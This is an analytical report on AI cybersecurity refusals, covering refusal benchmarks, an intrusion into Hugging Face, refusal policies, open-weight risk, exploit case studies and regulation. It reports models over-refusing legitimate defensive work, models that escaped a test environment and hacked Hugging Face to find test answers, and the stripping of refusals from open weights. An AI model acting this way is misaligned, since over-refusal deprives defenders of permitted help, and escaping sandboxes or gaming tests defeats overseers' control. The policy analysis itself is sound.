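Three security experts rated each proof of concept from 1 to 4 by how little work would remain to turn it into an attack. A proof of concept rated 1 might only crash a program, while one rated 4 already gives unauthorised access or needs only a trivial change to do so. The researchers treated ratings of 1 and 2 as safe and ratings of 3 and 4 as risky.

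An experiment supports that dividing line. When DeepSeek V4.1 Flash tried to build exploits for 27 flaws in the top category, it succeeded with 15 on its own and 26 when given a working proof of concept. However, any two experts rating the same proof of concept put it on the same side of the line only about 82 per cent of the time.

The 430 analyses and 157 lower-risk proofs of concept make up 587 safe requests. The 273 higher-risk proofs of concept and 430 exploits make up 703 risky ones. Saebo and colleagues combine a model's results into a measure called refusal quality:

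refusal quality = share of safe requests answered + share of risky requests refused − 1.

A perfect model scores 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. A model that answers everything scores 1 + 0 − 1 = 0, and one that refuses everything also scores 0. A model therefore gains nothing on this measure by being generally permissive or strict.

GPT-6 Astra scored highest, at 0.724. It refused every risky request and answered 425 of the 587 safe ones. A simple rule that allowed every analysis request and refused everything else would have scored slightly higher, at 0.733 (430 of 587). Astra's score therefore isn't evidence that it can distinguish a harmless proof of concept from a dangerous one.

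Five of the seven closed models, including Astra, refused every proof of concept and every exploit. Claude Opus 5.5 was the strictest, answering only 37.6 per cent of the safe requests. Since it refused all the proofs of concept, it must also have refused nearly half of the plain requests to find and explain a flaw.

Claude Opus 4.8 refused 93.0 per cent of the lower-risk proofs of concept but 75.8 per cent of the higher-risk ones. The difference may come from the types of flaw involved. Many lower-risk proofs of concept crash a program by corrupting its memory, which looks like advanced hacking. Many higher-risk ones insert a command into a web form, which can do much more damage but can look like ordinary web programming.

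The open models instead refused too few requests. GLM-5.3 refused none of the 1,290 requests, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash refused five, and MiMo V2.6 Pro refused ten. All ten of MiMo's refusals came from a filter run by the company hosting it. With so few refusals, all three models had a refusal quality of about zero.

The open models were nevertheless the most useful to defenders. On the 401 requests whose answers Saebo and colleagues could check automatically, they completed 62 to 68 per cent of the safe work, more than any closed model. They also completed 59 to 64 per cent of the risky work, so attackers could benefit from the same permissiveness.

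Provider filters and switches to an older model, which belong to the services around the closed models, accounted for 5,586 of those models' 5,614 refusals (99.5 per cent). The researchers counted a switch as a refusal and stopped the test there, although in ordinary use the older model might have given a good answer. The results therefore overstate how often a defender would be left with no help.

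In another respect, Saebo and colleagues understate how much refusals hinder defenders. They treat every exploit request as one that a model should refuse, but penetration testers write exploits as part of their job. They also ran each model only once, so small differences between models may be due to chance.

A late refusal can waste a defender's time without denying an attacker much. Opus 4.8 processed an average of about 247,000 tokens before a filter stopped it. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Terra had already produced working proofs of concept or exploits in 12 of the tasks that ended in refusal.

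The effect of explaining a request also varies more than the competition results suggest. On a sample of 50 flaws, Saebo and colleagues added realistic introductions, such as saying that the user was on a security team or taking a course. The share of safe requests that Opus 5.5 answered fell from 53 per cent to as low as 37. GPT-5.6 Terra refused fewer of the risky requests, and three other models barely changed. Explanations are therefore unreliable as evidence for developers, and even honest ones may not help defenders.

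### The Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026 an autonomous AI system broke into part of Hugging Face's internal network. The company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how a malicious dataset ran code on one of its machines. The intruder then stole credentials and moved through several groups of servers over a weekend.

Hugging Face wanted AI models to help reconstruct the attack from a log of more than 17,000 events. Its staff first tried leading closed models through commercial APIs. The log contained real attack commands and exploit code, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests.

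The team switched to GLM-5.2, which it ran on its own machines. Hugging Face says the AI analysis took hours instead of the usual days. Running the model in-house also kept the attacker's data, and the credentials mentioned in it, inside the company.

Five days after this disclosure, OpenAI (2026) announced that its models had carried out the attack. The company had been testing GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable internal model on ExploitGym, with their cyber refusals reduced and the usual classifiers switched off. The models escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face to look for the answers to the test. OpenAI later added Hugging Face to its trusted access programme.

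Hugging Face did not name the services that had blocked it or say how much time it lost. But the case shows that safeguards can block defenders from doing work that nobody intends to prohibit. Anthropic, for example, lists log analysis and incident response as benign. The students' log requests caused no trouble in the competition, but a question about a log is easier to recognise as harmless than thousands of lines of attack commands.

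Hugging Face's business includes hosting open models, so it has an interest in showing their value. Its conclusion was still moderate. It advised defenders to prepare a capable model of their own before an incident, and added that this was not an argument against safeguards on hosted models. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, went further and told Fortune (2026) that leading American closed models were dangerous to depend on during an attack.

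CAISI found that GLM-5.2 refused most requests with an openly malicious purpose, but the model still analysed the log. This suggests that a narrow trained refusal can leave at least some defensive work unaffected.

SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* also advises security teams to plan for blocked requests. Cisco Talos, the research arm of a company that sells security products, suggests automatically sending refused requests to a second model that the team controls. This is harder for a small organisation than for Hugging Face. Talos warns that buying the necessary chips can take months, and that few security teams have the specialists to run them.

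### Why most refusals can fall on legitimate users

Even an accurate safeguard can refuse far more legitimate users than criminals, because legitimate users are so much more common. Suppose a service receives 100,000 requests, of which 100 are malicious. It refuses 95 per cent of the malicious requests and 2 per cent of the rest:

- 0.95 × 100 = 95 malicious requests refused
- 0.02 × 99,900 = 1,998 legitimate requests refused

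In this invented example, the service refuses 2,093 requests, of which 1,998 (about 95 per cent) come from legitimate users. The same pattern appears whenever misuse is rare.

| Malicious requests per 100,000 | Legitimate requests refused | Share of refusals that fall on legitimate users |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2% | 95% |
| 1,000 | 2% | 68% |
| 100 | 0.1% | 51% |

The developer would have to cut its error rate from 2 per cent to 0.1 per cent to bring the share down to about half when only 100 requests are malicious. The service would also wrongly refuse security staff more often than the average user, because their requests resemble attacks. If all its mistakes fell on a group that sent 5,000 of the legitimate requests, it would refuse 40 per cent of them.

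The 95 per cent figure doesn't prove that the safeguard is a bad idea. It still answers 98 per cent of legitimate requests and stops 95 of the 100 malicious ones. Whether this is worthwhile depends on the harm it prevents. If H is the average harm that a refused malicious request would have caused, and c is the average cost of refusing a legitimate user, the benefits exceed the costs when

95 × H > 1,998 × c,

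or when H is more than about 21 times c. That is easy to believe if the refusal prevents a break-in at a hospital and costs a programmer five minutes.

If nine in ten refused attackers switched to another model and succeeded, the safeguard would prevent only a tenth of the harm, and H would have to be about 210 times c. A mistaken refusal during an attack can also do much more harm than five lost minutes. Neither Campbell and colleagues nor Saebo and colleagues measured how often a refusal allowed an attack to succeed, so nobody can yet reliably estimate either side of the comparison.

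### Judging the content of a request

In February 2026, Linder and colleagues, most of them at the security firm Irregular, proposed judging a request by its content and weighing its offensive value against its defensive value. A strict policy might allow only requests with low offensive risk and at least moderate defensive benefit. A more permissive policy could also allow riskier requests that are common in legitimate work. Linder and colleagues leave this choice to the developer.

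They compare two requests for a way to run software automatically whenever a device starts, one for a Windows computer and one for Cisco network equipment. Standard catalogues of attack techniques classify both identically. But many people have a legitimate reason to do this on Windows, and antivirus software would probably notice misuse. The Cisco request is less common, and the technique requires more expertise and is harder to detect. A policy that weighs risk against benefit could allow the Windows request and refuse the Cisco one.

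This approach would probably have helped Hugging Face. Linder and colleagues cite analyzing a network log for signs of intrusion as an example of a significant defensive benefit, and explaining an attack that has already happened gives the attacker little help. The approach would be less useful to a penetration tester who needs an exploit, because a criminal's request would have the same content.

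It also depends on ratings that are hard to produce. Linder and colleagues have not shown how to rate requests automatically. They used human experts, who sometimes disagreed about how much skill a task required. Rating requests one at a time can also miss an attack spread across many requests.

### Judging the target

*A New Framework for Cybersecurity Refusals in AI Agents* (Jones, Dziemian and colleagues, 2026) proposes that an AI agent should, when it can, investigate the system it is about to test before deciding whether to refuse. For example, the agent could examine a website's security certificate and page content to judge whether the site is a real service or a practice system.

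The framework divides targets into three groups. An agent should always refuse to attack systems in government, healthcare, the power grid or transport, where a mistake could be catastrophic. It should always help with obvious practice systems. For everything else, the decision depends on context.

Jones and colleagues tested eight models on web security tasks. In one test, they placed simple practice servers behind the addresses of real websites. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.1 Codex refused every time, although the servers were harmless. In a more realistic test based on real websites from the four sensitive fields, six of the eight models refused 5 per cent of the time or less. The models investigated the target and then refused because of what they had found, as the researchers wanted, in only 18 of the 800 runs.

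Better training might improve those results, but the framework has other limits. Most real security work falls into the middle group, where the agent still needs some way to decide. Under the rule for sensitive targets, the agent would also refuse to help the people who protect hospitals and power stations, some of whom need realistic tests more than anyone. By contrast, Anthropic's most trusted customers can get permission to test such systems.

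Many defensive tasks have no live target to inspect. Hugging Face had a log, for example, and a malware analyst may have only a file. Even when there is a target, the user may control what the agent sees of it. Jones and colleagues also found that models could mistake real systems for practice ones.

### Checking the user

Vetting addresses the missing information most directly because it gives the developer evidence of who is asking. OpenAI acknowledges that its earlier restrictions caused friction for people working in good faith, and introduced trusted access partly to reduce this. But it warns that approved users will still encounter some safeguards and refusals, and Anthropic gives a similar warning about its own programme.

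The checks can exclude capable people who lack the right paperwork. Under Anthropic's rules, an independent researcher can get access for defensive work but not for building exploits. A small testing firm without well-known credentials must have been registered for at least a year and employ at least two testers with recognised certificates. A firm that uses the model to serve clients needs separate approval for that service.

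Approval can be quick. AppSec Santa describes a case in which Anthropic's safeguards blocked a researcher in the morning and the company approved the researcher within three hours. The researcher considered the block correct. But the early approvals seemed to favour people with published research or other public evidence of their work, which a student or new employee may not have.

Although Anthropic's two-day target for basic defensive access is fast for an application process, it is slow for a company with an intruder on its network. Organisations therefore need to apply before an incident, and those with the smallest security teams are probably the least likely to do so.

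Vetting can confirm a person's identity and record more easily than their permission to do a particular job. Jones and colleagues point out that people can forge authorisation documents, and that a legitimate tester could still attack a system without permission. Developers therefore also monitor approved users, but neither vetting nor monitoring works for a downloaded model.

### Are broad refusals a price worth paying?

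Developers who block a wide range of cyber requests can argue that they have no better option as long as they can't verify users' intent. Anthropic expected Fable 5's wide safety margin to frustrate users, but accepted this so it could make the model's other abilities widely available.

Without these safeguards, Anthropic might therefore not have released Fable 5 to the public at all. Two months earlier, it had kept Mythos Preview from the public because it didn't have safeguards it trusted. A programmer who can use Fable 5 for most work, and an older model when a classifier blocks a request, is better off than one who can't use Fable 5 at all. Anthropic also describes the block on high-risk work as temporary, and it has since expanded access for vetted users.

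This argument is strongest when a model can do something that attackers can't get elsewhere. Anthropic applies this test to finding software flaws. It tries to block Fable 5 from finding flaws that other widely available models would miss, but sees a benefit in letting it find and fix the rest. As open models improve, they miss fewer flaws, so refusing the same work protects fewer people while still hindering defenders.

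The argument for refusing is also much stronger for exploits than for tasks such as hardening a server or reading a log. Those tasks help an attacker little, so refusing them is hard to justify even if it hinders defenders only slightly. Opus 5.5 refused nearly half of the requests to explain a flaw, which may hinder defenders more than the extra safety justifies, especially since the open models in the same study answered almost all of them.

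Broad refusals are harder for an open-weight developer to justify. Anthropic can lift a block for a hospital's security team, but a developer that trains the same refusal into public weights imposes it on every defender who uses the model as released. Both defenders and attackers could retrain their copies to remove it.

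## Are refusals in open models worth requiring?

A requirement is easiest to justify if it covers only requests that openly state a criminal purpose. Refusing those may stop some people who would never alter a model, and it hinders defenders very little. Requiring broader cyber refusals in open models is much harder to justify, because skilled attackers can remove them and defenders need the same help as attackers. So far, governments have mostly demanded testing, audits and export licences from open developers, and have left refusals to the developers.

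### Marginal risk

The marginal risk of an open release is the harm it adds beyond what attackers could already do, less the harm it helps defenders prevent. If A is the added harm and D is the harm prevented, then

marginal risk = A − D.

A required refusal should lower A, but it may lower D as well. Suppose it stops a share a of the added harm and costs defenders a share d of their benefit. The requirement helps when

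a × A > d × D.

A hypothetical model release adds 100 units of harm and helps defenders prevent 80, for a marginal risk of 20. People who lack the skill or patience to get round refusals cause a fifth of the added harm, and refusals stop half of that, or 10 units. If refusals also reduce the defenders' benefit by 5 per cent, or 4 units, the marginal risk falls to 14. If they reduce it by 15 per cent, or 12 units, the marginal risk rises to 22, so requiring refusals increases the risk overall.

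No one has reliable figures like these for a real model, partly because A depends on what counts as already available. GLM-5.3 added a lot to what attackers could do with Kimi K3, an earlier open model. It added nothing to what Mythos 5 could do, but hardly any criminal could have used Mythos 5 to build exploits. The fairer comparison is with closed models with their safeguards on, since that is how attackers get them.

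### Users who take the model as it comes

Refusals might deter unskilled or impulsive users even if experts remove them. Someone with a grudge and no training may ask a model for help once, get a refusal and give up. A model also makes the most difference to these people. De Gregorio expects open models to let people with basic technical knowledge carry out attacks they otherwise couldn't, while criminal groups and states mainly gain speed and scale.

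Fasano and colleagues judge that GLM-5.3's lax safeguards significantly increase what malicious users can do, which implies that stricter safeguards would have hindered some of them. But they did not measure how many people give up after a refusal, which is the most important number for deciding whether refusals are worth requiring.

A serious weakness of requiring refusals is that an amateur can download a copy of the model that someone else has altered to remove them. Petropoulos and colleagues count hundreds of these copies for gpt-oss alone. The problem is less serious for the largest models. GLM-5.3 is too big for most home computers, so a casual user will probably reach it through a company that hosts it, and the refusals will still be in place if that company runs the original weights.

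Learned refusals also work best against people who state a harmful purpose. In the counter-terrorism pilot, models complied much more often when the user claimed to be doing research than when the user expressed a wish to do harm. Refusals therefore probably do deter misuse, but only a narrow range of it. A requirement limited to openly malicious requests would keep most of that deterrent and rarely affect security engineers, who seldom ask for help with a crime.

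### Judging the release

Petropoulos and colleagues put more weight on the decision to publish a model. Refusals that users can remove in an afternoon may reassure a regulator or the developer about a model that is dangerous without them. De Gregorio adds that a law requiring developers to prevent such changes would be technically infeasible to follow.

OpenAI tried to avoid false assurance with gpt-oss by testing a version trained to do harm. Petropoulos and colleagues acknowledge that this approach may seem sensible, but object that OpenAI compared the result with other available models, a standard that changes whenever a new model is released. They also object that OpenAI made the decision without outside oversight. Within weeks, DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar capability and presented no comparable tests.

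One proposal is for shared standards, with stricter conditions for more capable models. In the most dangerous fields, developers might eventually give some weights only to verified users for approved purposes. That restriction would be hard to sustain, since one verified user could leak the weights to everyone. De Gregorio also suggests gentler measures, such as labels that disclose a model's known offensive capabilities and protection from liability for developers who test and report properly.

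A release standard binds only developers who accept it or whom a government can force to comply. If an American company holds back a model and a Chinese company publishes an equally capable one five months later, the standard has delayed access to that capability by five months. The delay is useful in cybersecurity, but it does not determine what happens once the second model is out. Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* also considers mistakes by governments and distributors. Those distributors could include websites that pass on altered copies of models.

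Developers can still train refusals into open models to deter casual users, while assuming that determined users will remove them when deciding whether to publish. It is a mistake to treat the refusals as a reason to publish.

### Saxe's case against restriction

The security researcher Joshua Saxe argues in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models* (2026) that restricting AI's cyber skills makes everyone less safe. Defenders greatly outnumber attackers, own more computing power and control the software under attack, so they can check it before release. Skilled attackers can already break into almost any organisation by traditional means. Saxe infers that defenders, who are losing, have more to gain from AI and more reason to adopt it quickly.

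On this view, attackers have little need for closed models, because they can take an open one that is a few months behind, strip out its safety training and fine-tune it for attack without any company watching. Blocking cyber work on closed services therefore mainly hinders people who obey the rules. Saxe wants developers to offer cyber capabilities widely through closed models, while monitoring use and responding quickly to abuse.

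Saxe also wants American companies to publish stronger open models, and accepts that this would give attackers more capability in private. Saxe thinks it would be more dangerous for democracies to run most of their AI on Chinese models that execute commands on their servers. Stopping the spread of these capabilities would take more cooperation between Washington and Beijing than Saxe thinks possible. The Five Eyes intelligence partners seem to have reached a similar view about the spread. In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Uren (2026) reads a joint warning from their cybersecurity agencies in June as an admission that governments can no longer confine these capabilities to well-meaning users.

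The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* raises the political objection that governments can use access restrictions as leverage over companies. It cites the export controls that took Fable 5 offline in June.

Saxe's argument is more convincing for closed services than for open models. Filters on closed services block a great deal of defensive work, but the open model GLM-5.3 refused nothing in the study by Saebo and colleagues. Refusals in open models hardly hinder defenders at present. Requiring models to refuse exploit requests in general could change that, but a narrow requirement probably would not.

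Defenders' advantage in numbers also helps only if they use it. Saxe lists the weaknesses that let attackers into most networks, including exposed administrator pages, missing second login checks and old software with known flaws. Organisations could have fixed all of these without AI. In another post, *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Saxe describes substantial gains for attackers too, such as the ability to find unknown flaws in private and run long frauds with little human supervision. Saxe still recommends strengthening defence and spending less effort on denying access.

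### Lambert's case for balance, and second thoughts

The AI researcher Nathan Lambert has long been sceptical of alarm about open models. His April 2026 Interconnects post, *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*, conceded that hacking was a more tangible danger than the mostly hypothetical biological risks people had raised about GPT-4.

In early October Lambert went further, writing that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos Preview had leaked in April. GLM-5.3 had reached similar capability, its weights had been public for over a month, and little had visibly changed. Lambert expected more incidents, but as an acceleration of existing trends, and thought events were disproving the warnings of crippling attacks.

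Several weeks of serious software disclosures followed. On 30 October, Lambert (2026) largely stood by the earlier claim in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, but admitted to being nervous about it and to not being a cyber expert. "Fine" now seemed to Lambert the wrong word for an expensive, forced change in how the industry handles software. Lambert also gave more credit to people in the AI safety community who had predicted a period of instability without predicting collapse.

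Two parts of the original argument still hold. First, an exploit is only one step in an attack, since a criminal with a browser exploit still has to get victims to visit a particular page. Second, open models provide balance, in Lambert's phrase, because defenders can use them too. Hugging Face's *AI and the Future of Cybersecurity* also argues that open models give defenders the class of tools available to attackers, which a few rich organisations would otherwise control. Hugging Face used an open model this way itself when it turned to GLM-5.2 after a break-in.

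Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* gives a different reason for calm. It contrasts criminal hacking with a takeover by a superintelligent AI, which would be foolish to wait for evidence of because the AI would hide its intentions until it could win. Hacking causes visible damage, perhaps billions of dollars' worth, long before it becomes a catastrophe, and society can respond as the damage appears. However, society can't recall an open model as part of that response.

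### Brockman's warning

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, made the opposite forecast in his August 2026 post *The Defender's Window*. He wrote that an open model due at the end of the month "seems likely to significantly accelerate the threat landscape". He did not name the model, but the post links to GLM-5.3, as The Next Web's *Greg Brockman says OpenAI underestimated its own models' cyber skills* points out.

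In the post, Brockman calls for neither a ban on open models nor refusals in them. Brockman expects attackers to get these skills within months and wants organisations to use the time. For example, Brockman describes asking ChatGPT to check a simple personal website. It found 13 problems in about 15 minutes and fixed them over the next hour. OpenAI is also training models to write more secure code, and Brockman thinks AI may eventually favour defenders.

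Brockman's company sells the tools that the post recommends and competes with open models. But Brockman and Lambert both expect an acceleration, even though their camps disagree. They differ mainly over how bad it will be and how much of it to blame on open weights.

### Epoch AI's attack on Firefox

Epoch AI tested part of Brockman's forecast by giving GLM-5.3 a task that a real attacker might set. When Mozilla fixes a flaw in its Firefox browser, the repair appears in public code before it reaches users. During this time, called the patch gap, attackers can study the repair to work out the flaw. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes how the model used this gap to build a web page that could read a file from a visitor's computer and send it to the attacker, without the visitor doing anything more than loading the page.

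GLM-5.3 succeeded against all six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October, using only information that was public at the time. It had up to 48 hours for each version, and its fastest attempt took 12 hours. For the most recent versions, it needed a second flaw that nobody had published. Epoch AI reported that flaw to Mozilla, which fixed it in its 27 October release.

The $1,000 cost of each attack excludes preparation. Epoch AI spent more than $100,000 on the Firefox research, including work on a realistic offline test environment, so an amateur could not have repeated the attack for $1,000. The researchers spent a similar amount on Chrome and did not break it.

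Neither the model nor any provider refused or blocked any of the work. The researchers did not state a criminal purpose, and GLM-5.3 does not refuse exploit work when none is stated. The experiment therefore shows that the released model's refusals did not hinder this attack, but it can't show how well, or for how long, a stricter refusal would have worked.

Closed models can also be used to exploit the patch gap. Anthropic used its own models to turn Firefox fixes into exploits. For the patches it studied, the median gap between a fix and its release was 19 days, so an attacker who built an exploit in two days would have had 17 days to use it. Mozilla has since moved to roughly weekly updates, but GLM-5.3 needed less than a week to build an exploit.

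The remedy is the same whichever model the attacker uses. Ament and colleagues advise software makers to ship fixes faster and to keep them private until they are ready for release. They do not say whether open models favour attack or defence overall.

### PHP2Shell

On 21 October 2026 the maintainers of PHP issued emergency fixes for two critical flaws in the language, which runs an estimated 70 per cent of websites. The flaws, nicknamed PHP2Shell, could let an attacker without an account take control of a vulnerable server, and many operators took their sites offline as a precaution. People came to call the month Black October because of these flaws and other serious disclosures.

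Researchers found the attack with closed models. *PHP2Shell* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that Ryan Austin of the security firm Calif began looking on 30 July with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Calif reported a working attack on 11 August, and OpenAI independently reported the same problem that day. Another firm, Wiz, later used GPT-5.6 Sol and Google's Gemini 4 Argon to find variants and check the repairs. Austin, whose knowledge of old PHP bugs guided the search, warns that a generic prompt would not have been enough.

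Ferreira (2026), in *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago*, notes that a small team of PHP maintainers knew of the bug in 2024. They had no proof that anyone could use it to take over a server, and work on a fix kept stalling. The working exploit seems to have given them the reason they needed to fix the bug. This supports the complaint that blocking exploit requests can hold back fixes as well as attacks.

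Getting from the first report to a public fix still took 71 days, about five times as long as Z.ai delayed releasing GLM-5.3's weights. Any delay meant to let defenders fix the vulnerabilities a new model finds would probably have to last months.

OpenAI says frontier AI found the flaws before attackers did, according to *PHP2Shell* (Constantin, 2026). That is probably right, although Amazon's decoy servers recorded an apparent exploit attempt on 17 October, before any public leak. Amazon does not know how the attacker learned of the flaw or whether the attempt would have worked on a real server. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) reports that mass activity began soon after the fixes came out and that many servers were running outdated versions of PHP.

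Few of these attempts are known to have succeeded. Greig (2026) reports in *Limited reports of PHP bug exploitation emerge* that the security firm GreyNoise had seen at least six successes by 29 October. In December, Irei (2026) was still asking in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the industry had overreacted.

One campaign does have a possible link to open models. The security firm Dream says a Chinese attacker searched for about 19,000 firewalls exposed to the internet, chose 240 targets and broke into 24, then concentrated on servers that appeared to belong to a US government-affiliated organisation. Dream found that the attacker had installed Claude Code, Anthropic's closed coding agent, and used DeepSeek and Kimi. Greig does not report what each model contributed, or whether the attacker downloaded DeepSeek and Kimi or used them through their developers' services. If the attacker used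 those services, the developers might have been able to see the requests.

The attacker also appears to have been skilled, using a custom exploit and a second flaw to gain full control of the firewalls. Learned refusals were unlikely to stop such a group. More recently, *China-Linked Hackers Suspected in AI-Assisted Breaches of Federal Agencies* (Bosch, 2026) reports that US officials believe hackers used an AI framework called ARTEX to break into systems at the CIA, the FBI and the Department of Agriculture. A framework can run on open or closed models, so its use alone doesn't show that the hackers used an open model.

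Black October is therefore good evidence that AI has sped up the discovery of serious flaws, but poor evidence about open models in particular. An attack would count against open weights only if it depended on a downloaded model and the attacker had no comparable alternative. Investigators can seldom establish either condition, so the absence of a confirmed case does not show that open models are harmless.

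### What the rules ask of open developers

The European Union has the most detailed rules, and they come closest to requiring a test with the refusals removed.

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Refusals | Tests with safeguards removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force | Not required | Not required by name, but the most capable models need adversarial testing |
| EU code of practice | Voluntary | Listed as one option | Expected in effect for the most capable models |
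| White House accord | Voluntary | None reported | None reported |
| Proposed US shutdown requirement | Proposal | None reported | None reported |
| China's export controls | Draft | None reported | None reported |

The AI Act covers any general-purpose model that a developer makes available in the EU. De Gregorio notes that publishing one on Hugging Face is enough, so the Act applies to Chinese and American developers too. The Act exempts free and open-source models from many duties unless they pose "systemic risk", a category based on a model's capabilities or the computing power used to train it. The developer of such a model must test it, including with adversarial methods, and reduce the risks it finds.

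De Gregorio criticises the exemption as ambiguous. Most open-weight models would not qualify under a strict definition of open source, which requires developers to publish their training data as well as their weights. A looser definition could let some capable models escape scrutiny they ought to get.

The final code of practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, gives developers a voluntary way to show that they meet the Act's requirements. For models with systemic risk, it lists cyberattacks among the dangers to assess and refusal training among the possible safeguards. It also calls for safeguards that withstand attacks such as fine-tuning, taking into account how the developer releases the model. A developer that releases its weights publicly could hardly meet that standard without testing what happens when users retrain the model. De Gregorio found that an earlier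 draft's provisions on protecting unreleased weights and monitoring models after release did little about weights that were already public.

President Trump and AI companies signed voluntary commitments, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in September 2026. Reuters reported on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. The auditors might ask how an open model behaves without its refusals, but the reported commitments don't require them to. Several of the six companies publish open models, but the group includes none of the Chinese developers whose models lead in cyber skill.

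A proposed requirement that developers be able to shut down their models, with fines of around $20 million a day, would in effect exempt open models because they can't comply. *AI #179 Part 2*, a post on the blog thezvi, supports the requirement but points out that nobody can build a kill switch into weights that other people hold. Some in the industry apparently want open-weight models banned. Lawfare cites a source close to the administration who told Axios that leading laboratories or their allies lobby it for a ban every three to five months.

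On 16 October, China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models and agents. AsiaOne reported that the draft would cover deploying restricted models overseas but not foreigners' use of them through websites, apps or programming interfaces. It would exempt technology already public through open-source releases or papers, and simplify licensing for new open-source exports. Until a final list takes effect, exporters must register the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk.

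One of the ministry's stated aims was to prevent misuse. Before the weights leave the country, a licensing official could in principle ask a company like Z.ai to show how its model behaves with its refusals removed. Once the weights were published, the exemption for public technology would apply, and neither the official nor Z.ai could recall the copies.
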